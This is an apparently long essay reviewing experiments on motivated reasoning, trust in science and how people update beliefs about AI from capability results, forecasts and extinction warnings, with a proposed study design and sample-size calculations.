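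In their second experiment, Little and Nunnari told another 1,500 people that they would write an argument for or against a measure, with a bonus if it was persuasive. They chose each person's side at random. People who learned their side only after reading four pieces of information ended up 7 points more favorable to a measure if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the gap was about 12 points. A random side is no evidence of whether a measure is good, so an unbiased reader would have no reason to process the same facts differently because of it.

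About half of the extra gap appeared while people were reading. The memory tests showed no clear sign that people forgot inconvenient facts, so selective attention seems more likely than selective forgetting. Other causes of order effects, such as people remembering the beginning and end of a list best, are less likely because the same change of order had no effect in the first experiment.

Little and Nunnari suspect that activists and politicians, who argue for a living, may be more prone to this bias than voters. If they are right, we should look for motivated reasoning about AI first among company spokespeople, critics who publish newsletters and others who have taken a side in public. But the ballot measures were deliberately chosen so that the parties had no settled position on them, and the participants had much less to lose than Omar does. The null result therefore doesn't show that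 someone with a livelihood at stake would read evidence fairly.

### Thaler's experiment

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) accounted for priors by tailoring the evidence to each person's beliefs. He asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions online about immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws.

If the question was about the murder rate in a certain year, each participant first gave a number that they thought the true rate was equally likely to be above or below, which is the median of their beliefs. Thaler paid them more the closer this guess was to the truth. Raising a guess a little helps if the truth is higher and hurts if it is lower, so people earn the most on average by choosing the number where the two are equally likely.

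Each participant then received a message saying that the true answer was either higher or lower than their guess. The computer randomly chose one of two sources to send the message and did not tell participants which it had chosen. True News always sent a correct message, and Fake News always sent a false one. Participants then said how likely it was that their message had come from True News, and Thaler again paid them for accuracy.

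An unbiased person learns nothing about the source from the message:

chance that True News sends "higher" = chance that the answer is above the guess = ½

chance that Fake News sends "higher" = chance that the answer is below the guess = ½

Both sources are equally likely to send either message, so a participant who thought there was an even chance of True News beforehand should still think so afterwards. This holds whether the participant expects a very high murder rate or a low one, because each person's guess is in the middle of their own beliefs. Participants also have no history with True News or Fake News. The design therefore rules out different priors and different trust in the source as explanations, leaving only what participants want to be true.

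People nonetheless put more trust in the messages they liked. In the earlier working-paper version, *The Fake News Effect* (2020), participants thought a message that favored their party was about 9 percentage points more likely to have come from True News than one that favored the other party. A 2019 replication found the bias again. Thaler reports evidence of the bias on all seven subjects and argues that it helps explain polarization and overconfidence.

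A nine-point bias is modest. If it is centered on 50 percent, people give a welcome message a 54.5 percent chance of being true and an unwelcome one a 45.5 percent chance. That is like believing that True News is 1.2 times as likely as Fake News to send good news. An average bias of this size would change Omar's odds only slightly, while the evidence he ignored had a weight of 9. But the average could come from a few people with strong biases and many with none.

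Even this small bias can make people's beliefs diverge. Suppose a woman hopes the true figure is higher than her guess, and a man hopes it is lower than his. If the message is "higher", she is 54.5 percent confident that it is true and he is 45.5 percent confident. If it is "lower", those percentages are reversed. Either way, she ends up 54.5 percent sure that the figure is higher than her guess, and he ends up 54.5 percent sure that it is lower than his. Both have moved towards what they hoped, though the messages contained no information about who was right.

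Little's proof still applies, since a participant with no preference about what is true could give the same answers. But that person would have to believe that the computer's random choice tends to be True News when the news is good for one party. Unlike a low prior or a bad experience with a source, that belief is not a reasonable basis for doubt.

The design works only if people think the answer is equally likely to be above or below their guess. Someone who privately thinks there is a 54.5 percent chance that the answer is above their guess should be 54.5 percent confident in a message that says "higher", so an unbiased person would show the whole effect. People who soften their guesses to sound reasonable might give such off-center guesses without noticing. Payment makes this less likely, and Thaler ran several checks on the result. He also inferred people's wishes from their party membership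 rather than assigning them at random.

The main drawback of Thaler's design is that it is unrealistic, as Little and Nunnari point out. People rarely get news that tells them only whether the truth is above or below what they thought, and no real source is known to be either always right or always wrong. The experiment can show that people are biased in favor of welcome news, but it can't measure how much of their doubt about a real company's report comes from that bias and how much from what they know about the company.

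This method would be easy to adapt to AI. Researchers could ask programmers and other people to guess the length of task that a certain model completes half the time, then tell them that METR's estimate is longer or shorter than their guess. The source of that message would be true or false at random. Programmers who fear for their jobs should trust "shorter" more than "longer", and other people shouldn't. This would test for Omar's reason while excluding Ruth's.

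### An experiment on evidence about AI

To study both reasons together, the experiment must use real sources. A suitable claim might be that AI agents can finish, without help, at least half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Researchers should test possible claims in a small pilot and choose one that people rate about 50 percent likely on average, so that belief has equal room to move up and down. The experiment would have four steps.

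1. Several weeks before, ask everyone the twelve-question scale of trust in scientists, along with questions on technological optimism, general attitude to AI and occupation. Recruit half of the sample from jobs that AI could take over, such as programming and translation.
2. On the day, ask how likely the claim is. Ask how often a university group, an AI company and a government institute would be right about such a thing, how well tests of this kind reflect real work, and which answer the person would prefer.
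3. Show each person one result, chosen at random. It is either a high score, which supports the claim, or a low score, which counts against it, and it comes from one of the three sources.
4. Ask again how likely the claim is, and how well the researchers did their work. Then show everyone all the evidence.

Measuring trust weeks before people see the AI result keeps the result from affecting their trust scores. Asking how reliable they consider each source, just before they see the result, provides the reliability figure needed for the Bayesian calculation. Including a government institute among the sources helps separate distrust of business from distrust of authority. People who doubt only companies will treat the institute like the university, while those who doubt all large institutions will treat it like the company.

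Each person should also see a safety test result, such as whether a model stayed within the permissions its user had set. This helps identify people like Tom, who dislikes AI in general and would doubt both a high capability score and a reassuring safety result, because both are good news about AI. Omar has an obvious reason to resist the capability score but much less reason to resist the safety result, unless he hopes that safety failures will keep his employer from adopting the model.

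### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how much weight different people would put on the capability result, from 1 (none) to 9 (full). The numbers are hypothetical and meant to show the pattern across each row.

| Explanation | High score, university | Low score, university | High score, company | Low score, company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low prior belief only (Ines) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
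| General distrust of science | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Distrust of AI companies (Ruth) | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Suspicion of companies' boasts | 9 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Motivated reasoning (Omar) | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Belief that tests are easier than real work | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

Ines doubts the claim before and after the experiment but gives every result full weight, so she would look like a skeptic in an ordinary survey but not in this experiment. People with a general distrust of science discount all four results, and their low scores on the trust scale weeks earlier should predict this. Ruth discounts both of the company's results. Someone who suspects the company only of boasting discounts its high score and accepts its low one, which would look like motivated reasoning if the experiment had no university results for comparison.

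The people in the last two rows are hard to tell apart. Omar gives less weight to high scores because they are unwelcome. The person in the last row does so because a model that passes a tidy test may still fail at real work, whereas one that fails the test will surely fail at real work too. Their weights differ only in degree, and in practice nobody could rely on that difference.

If motivated reasoning is the cause, people whose jobs are exposed to AI should discount high scores more than other people do. If people instead distrust the tests, those who expressed that doubt in step 2 should discount high scores whatever their job. These may be the same people, since programmers have exposed jobs and also have experience fixing an AI's code. Comparing exposed and unexposed people who doubt the tests equally helps, but some may doubt the tests because they want the high scores to be wrong.

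The best remedy is to randomly give respondents a reason to prefer one conclusion. Following Little and Nunnari, the researchers could tell some respondents that they will have to argue that AI can't do programmers' work, and others that they will have to argue that it can. Half of each group would learn their side before reading the result and half afterwards. If the assigned side has more effect on how respondents judge the result when they learn it early, motivated reasoning is affecting how they read AI evidence. But having to argue a side in a survey is a weaker motive than having a mortgage to pay, so this part of the study would show that the bias exists but not how strong it is in Omar.

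### How many respondents the experiment needs

The key question for motivated reasoning is whether exposure to AI at work changes how differently people treat high and low scores. Statisticians call this an interaction, because it is a difference between two differences. Suppose exposed people move an average of 22 points towards a high score and 30 towards a low one, while unexposed people move 29 and 32. Then

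interaction = (30 − 22) − (32 − 29) = 5 points

The unexposed group's 3 points might come from suspicion of boasts or doubts about tests, which the exposed group may share. The exposed group's remaining 5 points are the estimated effect of the stake.

A 5-point interaction is a reasonable size to plan for. Someone who starts at 50 percent and gives a high score a weight of 9 moves to 90 percent, while Omar, who gives it a weight of 1, stays at 50, a difference of 40 points. If one in eight exposed respondents behaved like Omar and the rest were unbiased, the average difference would be 5 points. The order effect in Little and Nunnari's second experiment was also about 5 points.

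If the sample of *N* people is evenly divided between the four groups, and answers vary with a standard deviation of *s* among people with the same prior, then

standard error of the interaction = 4*s* / √*N*

The standard errors that Little and Nunnari report imply that *s* was 18 to 20 points in their experiments. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent threshold, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. With *s* at 20 this gives

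*N* = (2.8 × 4 × 20 / 5)² ≈ 2,000

About 2,000 people would therefore be enough to test the interaction, averaged over the three sources. If a fifth of participants drop out between the trust survey and the experiment, the researchers need to start with 2,500. An ordinary cross-section of the public would include fewer people with exposed jobs. If a fifth of respondents were exposed instead of half, the study would need about 3,100 people, before allowing for dropout.

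The number of people needed is very sensitive to the size of the effect. An interaction of 2.5 points instead of 5 would require 8,000 people. Finding a 5-point effect within each source separately would take about 6,000, so an experiment with 2,000 could not show whether people are more biased when they read a company's report than when they read a university's. Beliefs about AI might also vary more than opinions on ballot measures did.

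Detecting the effect of general trust takes fewer people, because it doesn't require a difference between differences. With 2,000 respondents, the experiment could detect a gap of about 1.3 points in belief change between people one standard deviation apart on the trust scale. If general distrust of science leads people to reject AI evidence to any important extent, an experiment of this size should find it. A null result could rule out all but small average effects, at least among the kind of people who join survey panels.

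### Why the findings should be real

Inventing the results shown to participants would be the easiest way to fill every cell of this experiment. Lord and his colleagues did this, and the practice is still common, but it is a poor choice for this subject.

Survey participants who read a false result about AI safety may still believe it after the researchers correct it, or may stop reading before the correction. They could then avoid a useful tool because of an invented failure, or rely on an unsafe one because of an invented pass. Attributing an invented result to a real university or government institute also harms an uninvolved organization.

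Deception also distorts the measurement. Some respondents will suspect that the result is fake and give it no weight, and the analyst will record them as distrusting the university. These respondents probably had low trust to begin with, so the error would inflate the measured link between general distrust and rejection. Lying to respondents also gives them good reason to trust researchers less in the future.

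Little and Nunnari's ballot-measure experiment is a better model because every statement in it was true. They found real measures with supporters in both parties, then randomized which measure each person saw first and which supporters appeared as endorsers. Experiments on how people judge evidence about AI could also use real findings on both sides. For example, METR's tests support the claim that AI can handle programming tasks lasting several hours, and OpenAI's records of its researchers' work count against it.

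Varying the source honestly is harder, because researchers can't truthfully attribute a company's result to a university. They could look for tests that several kinds of organization carried out together, and truthfully name a different partner to different respondents. They would need to tell everybody the full list at the end. If they can't find real results for all six combinations of score and source, they should leave out the missing ones and say so. They could also follow Thaler and stay honest by warning respondents in advance that some messages will be false. But the warning would encourage everyone to doubt every message, and that doubt would be hard to distinguish from the distrust under study.

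## What happens when people are shown forecasts, evidence or warnings about AI?

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to read different material about AI and then compared their answers. These experiments are simpler than the design set out above, and none of those described here tests whether people with little trust in science respond less to evidence about AI. They do show how much people's views change after reading, and one of them varied both the message and the person it came from.

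### Changing the message and the messenger

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly divided 2,142 Americans from Prolific into five groups of about 430. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, or by 40 percent if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Another two read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. For each message, one group's text cited a scientist or a scientific study, and the other's cited a news article for the same facts. The fifth group read no message.

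Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The group that read nothing averaged 8.5, and the table shows how much the other groups' averages differed from that.

| Message | From scientists | From a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will save energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI will use a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message made a clear difference, of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, but its source made almost none. People had said beforehand that they trusted information from scientists far more than information from the news media, with averages of 74 and 47 out of 100 in the group that read nothing. If readers weighted a message by how much they trusted its source, the scientists' versions should have moved them further, but on average those versions moved them about one point less. The published standard errors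 imply that scientists could have been anywhere from about 6 points less persuasive to 4 points more.

This is the best evidence so far that distrust of the messenger isn't what limits people's response to information about AI. But the labels were only a few words long, and readers of the news version may have assumed, correctly, that scientists had done the research behind it. No group read a message from an AI company, the source people have most reason to doubt.

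Brodeur and colleagues also asked participants what the text implied about AI and the environment. The average answers were above 70 for the hopeful message and below −70 for the gloomy one, so people had understood what they read. Their own views ended at about 29 and −21, roughly a third of the way from the comparison group's views to their ratings of the text. Moving only part of the way is a sensible response to a short text that is probably true but leaves a lot out. Both messages can be true, since AI can save energy in buildings while using a great deal of it in data centers.

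Some readers applied the message to AI in general. The hopeful text was about buildings, but it made readers more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, by 8 points on the 200-point scale. The gloomy text lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by about 10 points. Many people may let their general feeling about AI shape their answers to specific questions, though less than Tom, who dislikes AI and says no to every question about it.

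The researchers measured trust in scientists before anyone read anything, and planned to test whether it altered the effects, but they left that test for future work. They did include trust as a control variable, which is a different thing. In a simple model,

belief = *a* + *b* × message + *c* × trust + *d* × message × trust

the coefficient *c* shows whether trusting people are more hopeful about AI whatever they read. The coefficient *d* shows whether the message moves trusting people further than distrustful ones, and the published models leave it out.

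The missing test of whether the messages' effect depends on trust in scientists needs no new interviews. Readers of the hopeful and gloomy messages ended up 50 points apart. With about 860 people in each group, the sample is large enough to detect that gap shrinking by about 7 points for each standard deviation decrease in trust. If distrust of scientists makes people ignore evidence, the gap should shrink by much more than that, at least for the scientists' versions of the messages.

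### Warnings of catastrophe

Critics often say that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons in the first half of 2024. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a comparison group read no headlines.

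The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, also used in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, a smaller share of the scale, and was no longer significant after correcting for the large number of tests. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophes whichever headlines they had read.

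Warnings of extinction affect people, but only slightly. Hoes and Gilardi did not vary the source or report a measure of trust in science. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so some readers' opinions of that newspaper may also have affected their responses.

Campaigners have found warnings about extinction hard to use. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the theme that least motivated people to act, while jobs and children motivated them most. The researchers think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers with no connection to their own lives. The first of these would be a kind of motivated reasoning, but a message can also fail to motivate people who believe it. Someone who accepts that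 AI might end humanity may see nothing useful to do about it, whereas a parent who hears that chatbots harm teenagers can take away their child's phone.

### Forecasts of job losses

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes it. Three groups read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth group received no forecast. In each forecast, experts predicted that machines could replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses.

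Forecasts with earlier dates did not generally make people more concerned about losing their jobs, and they didn't raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the forecasts modestly increased concern about unemployment caused by technology. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, perhaps because people found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

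That explanation does not require people to distrust experts. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will replace a large share of workers by 2026 and a 50 percent chance that it will by 2060, and that an expert's forecast doubles the odds she gives to either claim. Her estimate for 2026 rises from 5 percent to about 10, and her estimate for 2060 rises from 50 percent to 67. She gives both forecasts the same weight, but her 2060 estimate rises by nearly four times as many percentage points.

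Motivated reasoning could produce the same result. A 45-year-old programmer can accept that AI will take over his work in 2060, since he will have retired by then, but he has a strong motive to reject the same forecast for 2026. Comparing people who will still be working in 2060 with people who will have retired would help distinguish the two explanations. If motivated reasoning is responsible, the older group should accept the 2060 forecast more readily, and if prior beliefs are responsible, age should matter much less.

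Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found the forecasts. The published summaries also include no measure of trust in science. The policy results are weak evidence of whether people believed the experts, because a person can expect mass unemployment and still oppose a basic income.

### News about AI and news about other science

In the spring of 2024, Nikolova and Angrisani gave 1,491 Americans from a probability sample three short articles each, on language, medicine and personal relationships (*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, 2025). Half read about advances in AI and half about other scientific advances in the same areas. After each article, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided."

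| Subject | AI article | Other article | Gap in trust (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 |
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language from rhythm | 0.75 |
| Relationships | Chatbot companions such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | 1.22 |

People trusted the AI advance less in every case. This may not show that they resist news about AI, because the articles differ in more than whether they mention AI. Trusting a discovery about the brain means believing it, while trusting a chatbot companion might mean being willing to confide in it, so a reader could believe the whole article about Replika and still give the lowest score. The medical articles are the fairest comparison, because both describe a tool that doctors might use, and the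 gap between them is the smallest. That gap was almost entirely among women, at 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 among men.

The gap did not depend on how much people already knew about AI or science. In medicine, lower excitement about the AI tool accounted for about half of the gap, and poorer understanding for almost none. In *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, published by the Brookings Institution, the two researchers suggest that clearer communication about AI's benefits could build trust. They may be right, but people rated their excitement and trust together, right after reading, so existing distrust of AI may have led some to report little excitement.

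The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether the AI articles raised or lowered anyone's trust. Nikolova and Angrisani also don't report a measure of general trust in science, but they did match their results with panel members' personality scores from other surveys. If the same panel has ever answered questions about trust in scientists, researchers could match those answers too.

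### Before and after, with no comparison group

Other researchers have asked people the same questions before and after a warning and treated the change as its effect. This is weaker evidence, because people who have just read a frightening article can guess what sort of answer the researcher expects, and some answers drift whenever people think about a question twice. A comparison group makes it possible to subtract such changes:

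effect = (after − before, with the warning) − (after − before, without it)

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little sign that it does. Of their 815 American participants, recruited between January and May 2026, 97 read excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. The team added this group only to check that a single reading session could shift opinions at all, and compared its members' answers with their own earlier ones.

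The warnings shifted some opinions. Hou and colleagues report the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if people's views changed than if they didn't. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for a less positive view of AI's effect on society and 37 for less confidence in safety testing. The evidence favored no change in whether people expected AI to replace human workers. It was inconclusive on whether views changed about the possibility of humans losing control of AI, a common theme of such warnings.

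The result on safety testing is less secure than the Bayes factor suggests. The researchers used different questions about it before and after, in a fixed order, so the second set may simply have drawn more doubtful answers. The other four groups answered the same two sets, so anyone could check this by applying the formula above to the published data. The question about society was the same both times, so the drop there is more convincing.

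Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was presenting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI that he coauthored. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin raised counterarguments in a longer conversation, and finally the audience asked questions. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

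Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. This may be because the arguments were new to the newcomers and familiar to the experts, though newcomers may also have felt more pressure to agree with a confident speaker.

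The audience was not representative of the public. People chose to spend an evening on the subject, and 93 percent already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the results. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if all of them had stayed and kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4. If they left because the talk annoyed them, the rise would have been even smaller. Soares also helped to evaluate his own talk. The researchers list most of these problems in their paper.

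The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes an earlier study of 500 American and Dutch participants recruited through Prolific. Each read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI, including one in which Elon Musk gives a warning. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. These participants had not sought out the subject, so they are closer to the public than the Harvard audience. However, the study had no comparison group and did not check how long the change lasted, and the observatory campaigns on these risks. Neither study measured trust in science.

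### Telling people what scientists think

Consensus messaging tells people how many scientists accept a conclusion, rather than presenting the evidence for it. Campaigners do this with the 97 percent figure on climate change. For this to work, people who underestimate the agreement must correct their estimate, and they must give scientists' opinions enough weight for the correction to make them more likely to accept the conclusion.

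Telling people that climate scientists agree changes their estimates of that agreement much more than their belief in climate change. In a test in 27 countries with more than 10,000 people, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) found that the message corrected estimates of the agreement by nearly half a standard deviation but raised belief in climate change by only about a tenth of one. The message worked better among people with less trust in climate scientists, who had tended to underestimate the agreement most. Low trust in that study therefore did not mean that people ignored scientists. In Orchinik and colleagues' experiment, prior trust hardly mattered either way.

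Telling people how many scientists agree, as campaigners do with the 97 percent figure for climate change, is hard to apply to the dangers of AI because researchers have no comparable consensus. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares cite, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 percent and the mean was 16 percent, so a campaigner could truthfully quote either. Researchers also disagree about the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who took part and later regretted it, objects that its scenarios did not explain how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that it matters whether most researchers are worried, even if that isn't the only thing worth asking them.

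An accurate message might also make many people *less* worried. In a poll of 2,407 Americans in June 2023, Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15 percent, the mean was 26 and the most common answer was about 1. Suppose that people who hear the experts' median estimate of 5 percent move part of the way towards it:

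new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × 5 percent

Here *w* is the weight a person gives to experts, from 0 to 1. Suppose the experts' estimate is 5 percent. A trusting man with a *w* of 0.5 who began at 50 percent drops to 27.5 percent, while a distrustful man with a *w* of 0.1 who also began at 50 percent drops only to 45.5 percent. A trusting woman with a *w* of 0.5 who began at 1 percent rises to 3 percent. All three move closer to the experts, but the trusting man ends up less worried than the distrustful one. A researcher who counted only increases in worry as acceptance would wrongly conclude that the trusting man had rejected the experts' estimate.

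Reading a short text did not clearly change experts' views either. In his survey of AI researchers, Field randomly assigned each of them one of four texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not discuss extinction. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Field suggests that experts hold firm worldviews that are hard to change. The small sample is a simpler explanation. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the survey could have detected only a very large difference between texts. Some readers also had specific objections. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", objecting to the argument rather than to who made it.

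Consensus messages would suit some other evidence about AI much better. The Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, and Rubinstein's own checks confirmed it. Researchers could tell people this and test whether they become more convinced that AI can do advanced mathematics. The 2023 statement on extinction would also suit an experiment, because researchers could truthfully tell some people about the scientists who signed it and others about the company executives who did. None of the experiments here varied who had signed a warning. Menon and Zhang's study comes closest, but it didn't name its experts.

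### Why do people move so little?

The table shows what each study can contribute to the question of trust.

| Study | People | Comparison | Trust in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142 | Random groups, one of which read nothing | Measured, but not tested as an influence on the effect |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Random groups, one of which read no headlines | None reported |
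| Menon and Zhang | 2,440 | Random groups, one of which saw no forecast | None reported |
| Nikolova and Angrisani | 1,491 | Random groups that read about AI or other science | None reported |
| Field | 111 | Random groups, one of which read a neutral article | None reported |
| Hou and colleagues, severe-risk articles | 97 | The same people beforehand | None reported |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | The same people beforehand | Not measured |
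| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 | The same people beforehand | None reported |

No study in the table shows whether trust in science changed how people responded. Distrust could explain the small effects, but so could motivated reasoning, weak information, or information people already had.

Distrust of scientists seems unlikely to be the main reason. Brodeur and colleagues' participants trusted scientists a good deal on average, yet shifted their views only a third of the way towards the message. They shifted just as far when the message came from the news media, which they trusted much less. Strong distrust could matter for a minority that survey panels seldom reach. Distrust of AI companies could matter more, but no experiment in the table tests it.

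If motivated reasoning were at work, people would resist unwelcome messages more than welcome ones. In Brodeur's experiment, the pessimistic message changed people's views more than the optimistic one. Participants who read nothing expected AI to be good for their own lives, so bad news about it was presumably less welcome to most people in the study. This counts against a general tendency to resist bad news about AI. The result is weak evidence about people with more at stake, since few of Brodeur's participants stood to lose a job over AI's electricity use. People's wishes should matter most when they read forecasts of job losses, and the results for those forecasts fit both explanations.

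Weak information explains more of the pattern than distrust of the source does. The effects are largest on the question that a text directly addresses, smaller on related opinions and usually smallest on policy. In Brodeur's experiment the gloomy message changed views of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, views of its effect on humanity by 10 and support for regulating AI companies by 5. Distrust should have weakened the first effect too. Familiarity with the arguments could explain some small effects, since the Harvard newcomers changed their views more than people who already knew the arguments. It is less likely to explain the small effects in Brodeur's experiment, where people who read any of the four texts rated themselves as *less* informed about AI and the environment than people who read nothing, apparently because the texts had shown them how much they didn't know.

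Whether an effect is too small depends on how much the information should have changed people's minds. The rise from 13.5 to 20.3 percent in the Existential Risk Observatory's study is roughly what would happen if an average participant gave the article or video a weight of 1.6. For the Harvard event, the weight is about 1.3. Both are far below the weight of 9 that Omar should have given a company's report he trusted. But that report described a test, while the videos and the talk mostly presented opinions that other experts dispute. For someone who knows about that dispute, a weight of 1.3 or 1.6 may be about right.
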